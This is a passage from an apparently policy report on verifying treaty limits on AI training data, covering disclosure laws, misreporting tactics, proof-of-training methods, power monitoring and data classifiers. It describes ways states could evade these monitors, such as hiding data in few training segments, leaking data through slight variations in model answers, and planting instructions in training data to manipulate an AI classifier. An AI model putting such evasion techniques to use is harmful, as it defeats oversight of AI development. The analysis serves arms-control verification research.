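- the sources of the training data and the amount from each
- the domain share and the unit used to measure it
- the base model, if there was one
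- any later fine-tuning
- the number of parameters and the training compute
- the site, the number of chips and the dates

A verifier can check some of these items against one another. Suppose a state declares a model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 500 billion tokens at a site where 1,000 H100 chips ran for 30 days. The training took 2.1 × 10^22 operations by the formula C = 6 × N × D. At realistic speeds, the chips could have performed about 10^24, nearly 50 times as many. The state would have to explain the gap, though the explanation may be innocent, since chips also run finished models. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that data centres keep a registry of what their chips do. A state could then show that it had too few unexplained chip-hours for a forbidden training run.

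Scher describes two additions that would take little effort. Organisations could keep meeting notes, code changes and other records for inspectors to request, and several employees from different divisions could regularly sign a statement that no forbidden work was under way. Scher expects the signatures to be ineffective against a highly competent adversary, and a defence ministry would be one.

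### What companies already disclose

Two laws already require AI developers to describe their training data publicly. The EU's AI Act requires a summary for every general-purpose model on the EU market, including open ones. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the format. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024), or AB 2013, lists 12 topics that developers of publicly available generative AI must cover on their websites. Both laws are meant mainly to inform copyright holders and the public, and neither requires all the information that a domain threshold would need.

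| Item | EU template | AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Large public datasets and main websites by name; most private data in general terms | Sources or owners of the datasets, in summary |
| Amounts | One of three bands for each type of data | Number of data points, in general ranges |
| Domain share | No | No |
| Base model | Yes, if it is already on the EU market | Not expressly |
| Later fine-tuning | Yes, in updates | Yes, if it materially changes the system |
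| Training compute | No | No |
| Sites | No | No |
| Dates | Latest data collection and market release | When the data were collected and first used |

The EU's bands for text are very wide: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. A model with 7 billion parameters whose training text falls in the middle band could have taken between 4.2 × 10^19 and 4.2 × 10^23 operations to train, so the band does not show whether it exceeded a threshold of 10^23. The Commission also chose not to require disclosure of the exact mix of sources, partly to protect trade secrets, and without the mix nobody can work out what share of the data comes from a given domain.

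The template requires the least detail about private data, which armed forces use most. A developer must name any public dataset that makes up more than 3% of its public data of that type. For data licensed from rights holders, it only has to confirm that it has licences and tick a box for text, images, audio or video. It must name other private datasets from third parties only if their use is publicly known. Intercepted calls or drone footage that a state collected itself would probably go under "other sources", where a general description is enough.

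Both laws largely exclude military models. The EU's exclusion for military systems applies here too, and AB 2013 exempts any system "developed for national security, military, or defense purposes" that only federal bodies can use. A company that also sold the same system to the public would still have to describe its data. AB 2013 also exempts systems whose sole purpose is to help ensure "security and integrity", which could include a model built only to defend networks. A treaty that copied this exemption would let a state withhold a cyber-offence model's training data by describing the model as defensive.

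### Compliance and litigation in 2026

The EU duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it for another year. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026) searched for summaries in January 2026 and found five, one of which did not claim to be a summary under the Act. They found none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. According to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, OpenAI released GPT-5 days after the duty began, with only a very brief description of its data.

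Blankvoort and colleagues scored the five documents on up to 242 points and gave the Swiss model Apertus 93% for transparency. Microsoft's document for Phi-4, the only one that did not claim to be a summary under the Act, got 33%. It answered a question about public data by stating that "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". Bria AI's summary scored 95% for usefulness, but the company used only licensed data and so had relatively little to disclose. The researchers had no access to the training data, so a clear and complete summary could have scored well even if it was false.

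More companies complied as enforcement approached. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted 39 summaries in the first week of August. The lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* later counted 80, many of them vague or incomplete, and cites a press report that the Commission's AI Office is investigating compliance. The prospect of fines, which can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, probably explains much of the increase. A treaty body would have no comparable power over the United States or China. Even the AI Office checks only whether a company has filled in the template correctly, not whether particular works were in the training data.

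California's law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. xAI, the maker of Grok, had sued three days earlier to stop the state from enforcing it. A federal judge refused to block enforcement while the case continued (PPC Land, *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, 2026). An appeals court heard the company's arguments on 18 November and had published no decision by 28 November (Popular AI, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, 2026). The duty to disclose therefore still applies. The law sets no penalty of its own, so the state would probably have to enforce it through its general law on unfair competition.

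### Six kinds of misreporting

A state could mislead a verifier by making a false statement, which would breach the treaty, or by making a true one that exploits a loophole in the treaty's wording.

| What the state does | Line of the declaration affected | Possible trace | Breach or loophole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves data out | Sources and amounts are false | The model knows things that the declared data do not contain | Breach |
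| Gives data a harmless label | The description of a source is false, and usually the domain share too | Samples that do not fit the label | Breach, unless the definition is open to dispute |
| Keeps the domain share just under the limit | None, if the count is honest | Filler data with no clear use | Loophole |
| Passes on domain knowledge through another model's outputs | Sources are true but omit what the other model learned from | AI-written text; unusual mistakes that both models make | Loophole, unless the state must declare the other model |
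| Divides one project into several runs | Base model and total compute are false or incomplete | Runs that share staff and data, or start from one another's results | Loophole if the limit applies to each run; breach if it applies to the model |
| Adapts the model after declaring it | Later fine-tuning is out of date | The model in use differs from the declared one | Loophole until an update is due, then a breach |

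These traces justify asking questions, but none would prove a violation. A model might output details of a secret radar because its developer left data out of the declaration, or because someone had described the radar in a magazine.

An implausibly low number may be the first sign of an omission. In a copyright case against Meta, the company disclosed nine magazine issues, spread over 17 years, as training data. The judge said that the likelihood of its having used only nine "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. That remark was not a finding that Meta had hidden anything. A verifier could similarly compare a state's declaration with its public spending. If a government had signed a contract worth up to $708 million for labelling images, as the United States has, a declaration of only a few thousand labelled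 images would need an explanation.

It can be hard to judge whether a state has misreported its training data by giving it a harmless label. A state that describes intercepted military calls as radio broadcasts is lying. But if the treaty defines the domain by purpose, a state that describes aerial photographs of bridges as engineering data may be sincere, and the verifier cannot clearly establish a breach.

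A percentage limit still allows a lot of domain data in a large model. Scher suggests, as one possible restriction, that computer code make up no more than 5% of a model's training data. If the same limit applied to security text, a model trained on 10 trillion tokens could include 490 billion tokens of it (4.9%), almost 100 times as much as Cisco used for its security model. The state could comply without misreporting anything. A verifier might notice that several of the state's models were just under 5%, but preventing this would require a different rule, such as one that counts the operations used to train on domain data.

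The EU template already covers training on another model's outputs. A developer must name any general-purpose model on the market that it used to make synthetic data. It must also give information about any other models it used for this, including a general description of their training data if this is known and needed to prevent circumvention. AB 2013 requires developers to disclose only whether they used synthetic data. Scher suggests that an agreement might limit the amount of AI-generated data or the models that may produce it. A state that secretly used a forbidden model would then be in breach.

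The template also bars developers from splitting a public dataset into smaller ones to stay under the 3% limit and avoid naming it. A treaty could similarly require states to add together all training runs in which one starts from the parameters of another. This requirement would not cover a project in which separate teams trained several small models and then connected them, and it is not obvious that it should.

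Periodic updates can leave new training data undeclared for months. Under EU rules, a company that trains its own model further must update its training-data summary every six months, or sooner if the new data make a materially significant difference. An adaptation the size of Cisco's takes about a week on one H100, so a state reporting on that schedule could do about 26 of them between regular updates. A treaty could require notice before any adaptation, but this would produce a great many notices about harmless ones.

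Breaches and loopholes call for different remedies. After a breach, the other state can demand an explanation or an inspection, and may eventually suspend its own obligations. A state that uses a loophole has kept to the agreement, so accusing it of a breach would be unfair and would probably fail. The parties would have to change the text instead, and the state that benefits could refuse. A general ban on circumvention would help with the obvious cases but also lead to arguments about motives.

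When the large developers failed to publish EU training data summaries for their new models before August 2026, they breached a duty that already applied, although the Commission could not yet punish them. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* instead suggests that they were exploiting a "legal gray area".

### How the Soviet biological weapons programme came to light

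The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded the weapons programme that the Convention banned. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, an organisation that officially developed vaccines and other medicines for civilian use. The Soviet Union thus misreported the work of tens of thousands of employees by giving it a harmless label. The Convention had no inspectors. From 1987, its parties exchanged yearly declarations about high-containment laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease, but the Soviet declarations did not disclose the weapons programme.

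One conspicuous sign had appeared in 1979, when anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a city with a military biological laboratory. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and American officials suspected a leak but could not prove it.

The cover story began to collapse ten years later, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the programme. Under British and American pressure, the Soviet government let experts from both countries visit four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. The visitors saw chambers for testing airborne microbes and other equipment better suited to weapons work than to making vaccines, but their hosts denied having an offensive programme. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who had helped prepare for the visits, left for the United States in 1992 and gave a fuller account. President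 Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme the same year. Scientists who later traced the Sverdlovsk victims found that most had been in a narrow zone downwind of the military laboratory.

No insider of Pasechnik's rank defected until 17 years after the Biological Weapons Convention was signed, and Russia never opened its military laboratories to the foreign experts. A secret AI project could stay hidden longer, because test chambers and fermenters are hard to explain away, while a targeting model uses the same chips as a weather forecasting model. A small adaptation may also need only a handful of people, leaving fewer potential defectors.

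Scher nevertheless thinks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering are likely to be the most effective ways to detect covert projects, and proposes secure channels, financial rewards and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. The rewards are modelled on a programme at the US financial regulator, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty body would need another source of money, since it would probably collect no penalties. It would also be asking people in intelligence units to commit what their own government regards as a serious crime.

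### What an honest declaration would reveal

Even a state that has broken no rule may be unable to declare its data fully. Suppose it trained a model on 40,000 hours of calls from the telephone exchange of a ministry in a rival state, recorded between March and September. If it declares the source, the ministry learns that someone has tapped the exchange. The dates show which conversations the state may have heard, and perhaps that it lost access in September. The ministry can then replace the equipment and look for whoever helped to install the tap.

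The same problem arises in the other military domains. If a state listed the secret software flaws used to train a cyber-offence model, its rival could repair them. A list of the sites in a targeting dataset would show which buildings the state was watching, and sample images would show how much detail its satellites or drones could capture.

Companies make a milder version of this argument. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes xAI's claim that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". The company adds that even a partial account of its sources could reveal to rivals what data to collect. California replies that the law requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified a specific trade secret it would have to publish. A company can show such a secret to a judge in confidence, but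 two rival states have no judge whom both would trust with their intelligence sources, and a state that identified the secret to its rival would be disclosing it.

A vaguer declaration would protect the source. Under the EU's categories, the state would declare the 40,000 hours of calls as "audio, 10,000 to 1 million hours". The same entry could describe recorded radio programmes, and it would still be accurate if the state had left out 900,000 hours of other intercepts.

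Another compromise is to allow gaps in a declaration but require states to mark them. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), a bill introduced in March, would require companies to disclose the broad size and composition of their training data and the compute they used. They could redact details to protect national security, but would have to mark and briefly justify each gap. In a treaty, this would at least prevent a state from presenting a partial list as complete. However, the justification might point to a source, and a state breaking the rule could use the same marks to hide forbidden data. If an honest state and a dishonest one declared the same gaps, a verifier could tell them apart only by checking the hidden data without reading it.

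## Checking a declaration against the training record

A verifier can test a state's declaration by repeating parts of the training. Training on the same data in the same order, with the same settings and starting parameters, should produce almost the same model. If the state secretly used other data, the repeated training will produce a different model.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed that rival governments use this fact to check each other's large training runs. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) turned the idea into a procedure and tried it on small language models. Both build on proof of learning, a 2021 method that lets developers show that they trained a model themselves. That method only has to stop a thief who wants to fake that proof with less compute than the developer used for training. A state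 that lies about its data, by contrast, has done the training, knows the true record and may be willing to use more compute on a forgery than it used on the model.

### Committing to the data before training

The procedure relies on hashes, which are short fingerprints that a computer calculates from files. Changing one character of a file changes the whole hash, and nobody can practically work back from the hash to the file or find a second file with the same hash. A state can therefore commit to a dataset without showing it to anyone.

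1. The state hashes every item in its training data, combines the hashes into one and gives the result to the verifier.
2. From the combined hash it calculates a seed, a number that a public program turns into the model's starting parameters and the order of the data.
3. It trains the model, saves intermediate versions at regular intervals and gives the verifier their hashes.
4. The verifier picks some of the segments between saved versions at random.
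5. The state loads the data and saved versions for those segments onto a computer that both sides trust. The computer checks them against the hashes, repeats the training and compares the result with the next saved version.

The seed prevents two known forgeries. A state could choose supposedly random starting parameters already close to the finished model, or order harmless data so that each training step pushes the model in a chosen direction. When the seed depends on the data, changing a single character produces different starting parameters and a different data order. The state then cannot search efficiently for a harmless dataset that leads to the model it already has. Choi and colleagues argue for this informally but do not prove it.

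When a verifier reruns a segment of training, the result may not match the original exactly, because chips can add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. The verifier therefore has to accept small differences, which a dishonest developer could exploit.

Choi and colleagues say their procedure does not apply to reinforcement learning, where the model's own attempts become its training data, so the state cannot hash the data in advance. For now, this excludes military training that uses practice cyberattacks or simulated campaigns. Fine-tuning is a smaller problem. It starts from a base model instead of random parameters, so the state would also have to supply the base model's training record or, for a public model, show that its starting parameters match the published file. Shavit would require a random start for every run, because a state could otherwise report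 one long run as several short ones.

### The memorisation test

Repeating a segment of training takes as much compute as running it the first time. Choi and colleagues therefore choose which segments to repeat with a test that needs less compute. A model does slightly better on data it has just trained on than on similar data it has never seen, and this advantage fades as training continues. Suppose a state says it used a particular article in the ninth segment. The verifier measures the model's loss on the article before and after that segment. If the state is telling the truth, the loss should usually fall by more than it does for unseen articles. The result for one article is weak evidence, so the verifier tests many.

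The researchers tried the test on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters that they trained on 8.8 billion tokens of web text. They also used three Pythia models, with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, because Pythia's developers have published the exact order of the training data. They simulated a developer who secretly skipped 5%, 50% or 95% of the data in a segment of GPT-2's training. By looking at only 1% of the data, they could consistently tell even the 5% omission, the smallest they tried, from no omission. The test worked less well on the smallest Pythia model, and the memorisation effect became clearer as models grew, which is encouraging for larger models. By the usual formula, though, the GPT-2 run took only 6.5 × 10^18 operations, about a fifteen-thousandth of the 2023 biological threshold.

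A state would falsely declare data mainly to hide other data it had used. If it declared news articles but trained on an equal number of tokens of secret intercepts instead, the total would still be right, but the verifier might notice that the model had not memorised the articles. If the state trained on the intercepts as well as the articles, a memorisation test would not reveal them, because the verifier would not know what to look for. Choi and colleagues confirmed this by adding undeclared web text or program code to single segments of GPT-2's training, and the memorisation test missed both. However, the parameters moved unusually far during those segments, and repeating the segments with only the declared data gave a measurably different model. The program code was the smaller addition, at 5%.

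The test catches some cruder forgeries. When the researchers joined the start of one training run to the end of another, the later versions of the model showed no memorisation of the data from before the join. When they smoothed the join with artificial in-between versions, those versions had not memorised the data they had supposedly just been trained on.

Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their methods would miss a modest amount of data added to a few segments. A state might also hide an addition by making smaller adjustments to the parameters than it declared. The memorisation test may need changes for models that go through a small dataset many times, as image models often do. The targeting model in the earlier example went through its images 100 times.

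### How many segments to repeat

If a fraction p of the segments contains false data and the verifier repeats k segments at random, the chance of picking at least one false segment is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

| Segments with false data | Chance of a catch with 100 repeats | Repeats needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 87% | 149 |
| 0.2% | 18% | about 1,500 |
| 0.05% | 5% | about 6,000 |

The last row is close to a real case. Cisco had about 5 billion tokens of security text. If a state had as much secret data and put it into separate segments of a 10-trillion-token run, it would fill 0.05% of the segments. A small dataset of this kind can be very valuable, but 100 repeats would miss it 19 times out of 20.

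The formula assumes a very long run. In a run of 10,000 segments, repeating about 4,500 would give a 95% chance of detection, but that means redoing almost half of the training. Shorter segments take less compute to repeat but require more saved versions of the model. Shavit notes that each version of a very large model may take up terabytes. At several terabytes each, 10,000 versions would need at least tens of petabytes of storage.

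A state could also spread the 5 billion tokens evenly over the whole run. Any segment the verifier picked would then be false, but only 0.05% of its data would be undeclared, and nobody has shown that repeating a segment can detect so small a difference. If the state concentrated the tokens instead, a segment made up entirely of unusual data might move the parameters far enough to attract attention.

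For the smallest models, the verifier can check every segment of a declared training run instead of sampling. A single H100 can repeat the targeting model's whole training in about 42 hours, or all of Cisco's added training in a week. The problem is that a state can leave such small runs out of its declaration.

### Comparing gradients

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) improves the comparison at the end of a repeat by using gradients, the corrections that training calculates for each parameter, instead of the parameters themselves. The system is for companies that want to check whether a contractor followed their instructions for fine-tuning a model. The researchers first repeated honest training on ten types of GPU, nine from Nvidia and one from AMD, to learn how much the gradients differ by chance. The system rejects any larger difference.

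The researchers tampered with 200 of every 1,000 intervals of training, for example by skipping a tenth of a batch or changing a single token in the input. The system caught every tampered interval and rejected none of the others. In separate tests of training without tampering, it wrongly rejected at most 0.43% of steps, and 1.1% of intervals when the researchers set the rejection limit on one dataset and used it on another.

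The same paper also simulated a contractor who knew the limit and stayed just inside it while steering a language model towards chosen wrong answers. The contractor changed 86% of the targeted answers when there was no check and none when the gradient check was used. A version of the memorisation test did not reduce the 86%, so a verifier should not rely on that test alone. Testing the finished model would not have helped much either, because in a similar attack on an image model, all ten planned errors succeeded while overall accuracy fell only from 93.14% to 93.06%.

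In a gradient check, the verifier repeats the training on the declared data, which can show that the state used other data. But the perfect detection rate applies only to the intervals that the verifier opens. In one of their cost estimates, Su and colleagues divide a run into 500 intervals and open 5% of them, or 25. A state that falsely declared its data for ten intervals would escape such an audit about 60% of the time.

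The results with different chips matter for a treaty because a verifier may not own the same hardware as the state it is checking. Other parts of the system suit companies better than rival states. The system relies on a committee with an honest majority, but two hostile states cannot form a neutral majority. It also relies on a deposit that a contractor loses for cheating, and losing a deposit would matter little compared with a military advantage. The committee also has access to the training data, and the researchers leave the problem of keeping that data private for others to solve.

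### Looking for training outside the record

An accurate record of one run does not rule out a second, undeclared run on the same chips. Three proposals would help a verifier look for such a run at a known site, but none of them helps with undeclared sites.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a device on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The device would hash everything that passes and send only the hashes to the verifier, while the state keeps the data. The verifier could later pick hashes and require the state to take the matching data to a secure facility for checking. If a state had misreported 0.1% of its records, checking 3,200 at random would have a 96% chance of exposing it. Optical splitters, which divide the light in a fibre, would let each side watch the other's equipment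 without interfering with it, so the two sides would not have to trust the same processor.

The device would give strong evidence of what data entered and left the data centre, and would stop a state from inventing a dataset afterwards. It would not show which of the data trained a model, so the verifier would still have to repeat the training. It would also miss data that a program generated inside the data centre or that was already there when the device was installed. Many military sites have no outside connection, so inspectors there would have to control the drives that people carry in and out.

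Nobody has built the device. The design would also leave one large leak, because a state could hide information in slight variations in a language model's answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a state could smuggle 40 million bits a second out of a 200,000-chip cluster this way, enough to extract a one-terabyte model in under three days. A model with 8 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, would take less than an hour. They expect that better methods for reproducing a model's answers exactly will stop much of this leak.

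Measuring electric current is simpler and has already worked on a small scale. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. A program learned the current patterns of the chip when it was idle or running a finished model, and raised an alarm at anything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained hidden training, including training disguised in five ways. In continuous monitoring, it caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, usually within a few seconds of the start. The shortest episode lasted about five seconds.

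The alarm means only that the chip did undeclared work. Kimpson found that both ordinary scientific computing and a training run whose results were all discarded set it off. The current therefore doesn't show what data was used. If a state declared a training run and secretly changed the dataset, the chip would presumably draw much the same current.

The method raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if that rate held, a site with 1,000 chips would produce more than 100 false alarms an hour. A state could also sabotage the method by training while the verifier recorded the permitted work used to set the alarm level. Adding 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings was enough to hide one kind of disguised training completely. The experiment used a single chip and a model with 168 million parameters. It did not test the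 disguise that worked best against two earlier detectors, a diluted form of low-rank adaptation. One of those detectors caught this disguise only 43% of the time. Low-rank adaptation fine-tunes a model by training a small number of added parameters, and armed forces could easily use it to specialise a commercial model.

Shavit proposes that each chip save a hash of part of the model in its memory at random moments, about once every ten days in the worked examples. Inspectors would visit a random sample of chips, and the state would have to produce a training record that explained each hash. This would link a chip to a specific training record, and so to specific data.

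The number of inspections needed depends heavily on the size of the training run. Shavit estimates that about 232 inspectors could detect runs of 10^25 operations among 10 million chips worldwide, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The estimate assumes chips three times as fast as an H100. Even with H100s, scaling Shavit's figures down to runs of 10^23 operations gives about 7.6 million chip inspections a year, or 7,600 inspectors. Smaller runs may leave no record at all, since a chip used for a week to fine-tune a model would have a 50% chance of saving no hash.

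### Guarantees built into the hardware

A more ambitious plan would build the verifier into the hardware. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a second processor sealed in a tamper-proof case with the AI chip. It could certify how much compute a training run took, or whether the run included particular types of data. They suggest that military data centres could stay cut off from all networks and release only short, verifiable statements of compliance.

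Both sides would have to trust the second processor. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could make its own version, and every device would contain both and shut down if they disagreed. They also suggest taking apart perhaps one finished device in 1,000 to look for sabotage, which would have a 63% chance of detecting a batch of 1,000 doctored devices. A state that wanted only eight doctored chips, enough for many of the specialised models discussed earlier, would have less than a 1% chance of being caught this way, although other checks during production might still expose it.

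Aarne and Petrie call the use of such devices inside weapons speculative. They ask how negotiators could turn an arms control promise into a rule that a computer can check, and how to stop a state from swapping in an unrestricted chip when a war begins. The hardware could prove that a program had examined the real training data, but someone would still have to write one that could recognise targeting or cyber-offence data.

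### Classifying secret data

Hashes and repeated training runs can prove that a state trained on a particular set of files, but not that the files are weather records rather than intercepted calls. Checking a domain threshold therefore requires a person or a program to read the files.

The draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would have American and Chinese inspectors review the code and data of medium-sized training runs. A commercial laboratory might accept this, but an intelligence agency would have to show its rival the intercepts in its training data. Scher suggests that AI could instead review an organisation's code and report only what is relevant to compliance. The same approach could be used for data.

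Shavit suggests holding such a review in a data centre that both sides trust, with no outside connection and no permanent storage. The two states could run it jointly or leave it to a third party. The state under review brings its data, the computers check the data against the hashes, and the verifier receives only a pass or a fail. Shavit would also let the verifier calculate properties of the training data from a random sample. For a domain threshold, the computers could run a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, and report only the share of the data that falls in the domain.

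The sampling itself is easy. The verifier picks hashes at random and the state has to supply the matching items, so the state cannot select harmless ones. If the true share is 5%, a sample of 10,000 items will normally give an estimate between 4.6% and 5.4%.

Mistakes by the classifier are a bigger problem. If it wrongly labels 1% of ordinary text as cyber-offence data, a model trained on no such data would appear to have a domain share of 1%. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, that is enough to reach a threshold of 10^23 domain operations. The parties could measure the error rate on public text and subtract it, but the classifier might make different mistakes on secret data. These errors matter much less for a small specialised model, whose training data may be almost entirely of one kind.

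A state could also disguise its data to evade the classifier. If it knew how the classifier worked, it could reword the items that the classifier would flag. If it trained a model from scratch, it could replace every token with another according to a secret table. The model would learn just as well, but the data would be unreadable to the classifier. The verifier could respond by counting all unreadable data as domain data. Scher warns that an AI reviewer must be hard to manipulate and good at the task, and that inspectors need to know that the right review took place each time. These requirements would also be difficult to meet with an AI classifier, especially if the training data could contain instructions written to manipulate it.

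Keeping the classifier secret would prevent some of this but create a risk for the state under inspection. A verifier could present a program as measuring the domain share when it actually searched for calls from one telephone exchange and encoded the answer in the last digit of the result. Both sides would therefore have to read the program before it ran. Rounding the result to a whole percentage, or reporting only whether it exceeded the limit, would leave less room for a hidden message. The parties would also have to limit the number of tests, because many small answers can together reveal detailed information.

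A program can apply a definition of domain data much more consistently when the definition is based on recognisable kinds of data, such as all aerial photographs above a certain resolution, than when it is based on purpose. However, a classifier cannot resolve a disagreement about what counts as domain data.

### What is ready and what it would cost

| Check | Evidence about the training data | Cost or time | State of development |
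|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation test | Whether the model saw most of the declared data | About 1.3% of the training compute, without repeats | Tested on models of up to 1 billion parameters |
| Gradient check | Whether the declared data produced the saved versions | About 14% extra compute with 5% of intervals opened | Tested on fine-tuning, without secrecy |
| Traffic hashes | What entered and left the site | A small engineering team for a few months, for a demonstration | Design only |
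| Supply current | None | A probe on each chip in the experiment | Tested on one chip |
| Second processor on the chip | Agreed statements about the data | Years of development | Needs research |

States could start keeping training records now. They would have to fix the order of the data, keep the seeds and store the saved versions of the model, which large developers already produce routinely. Shavit suggests that companies begin by publishing hashes of the records for their large training runs and helping each other check them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspection of data centres as deployable today, but says proof of training still needs research and lacks a working prototype. Su and colleagues' system is arguably such a prototype for small fine-tuning runs that the state is willing to show. Scher also thinks the methods of Choi and colleagues need more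 research before a treaty could use them.

Compute is a minor expense at the scale of a domain threshold. Repeating 1% of a run of 10^23 operations would take one H100 about a month and cost about $700 at the prices Heim and Koessler assume. Shavit expects the trusted data centre to be harder to maintain, partly because it may need a separate cluster for each type of chip. The percentage matters more for larger runs, and Shavit points out that developers would accept an overhead of 1% much more readily than 20%.

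Some chips, including the H100, can already run a program in a protected area and certify what it did. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that this does not yet work for jobs spread over several GPUs. The feature therefore can't be used for large training runs, but many targeting models and small adaptations fit on one chip, so it might be useful for them sooner. It would still have to withstand physical attacks by a state that owned the chip, and researchers have repeatedly broken similar protections on ordinary processors.

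New hardware will take much longer. The same study cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop chips that can securely measure their own compute, and another four years for them to spread widely. If chipmakers began in January 2027, such chips would come into wide use sometime between mid-2032 and early 2035. Older chips that lack this feature could still train small military models in the meantime and for some years afterwards.
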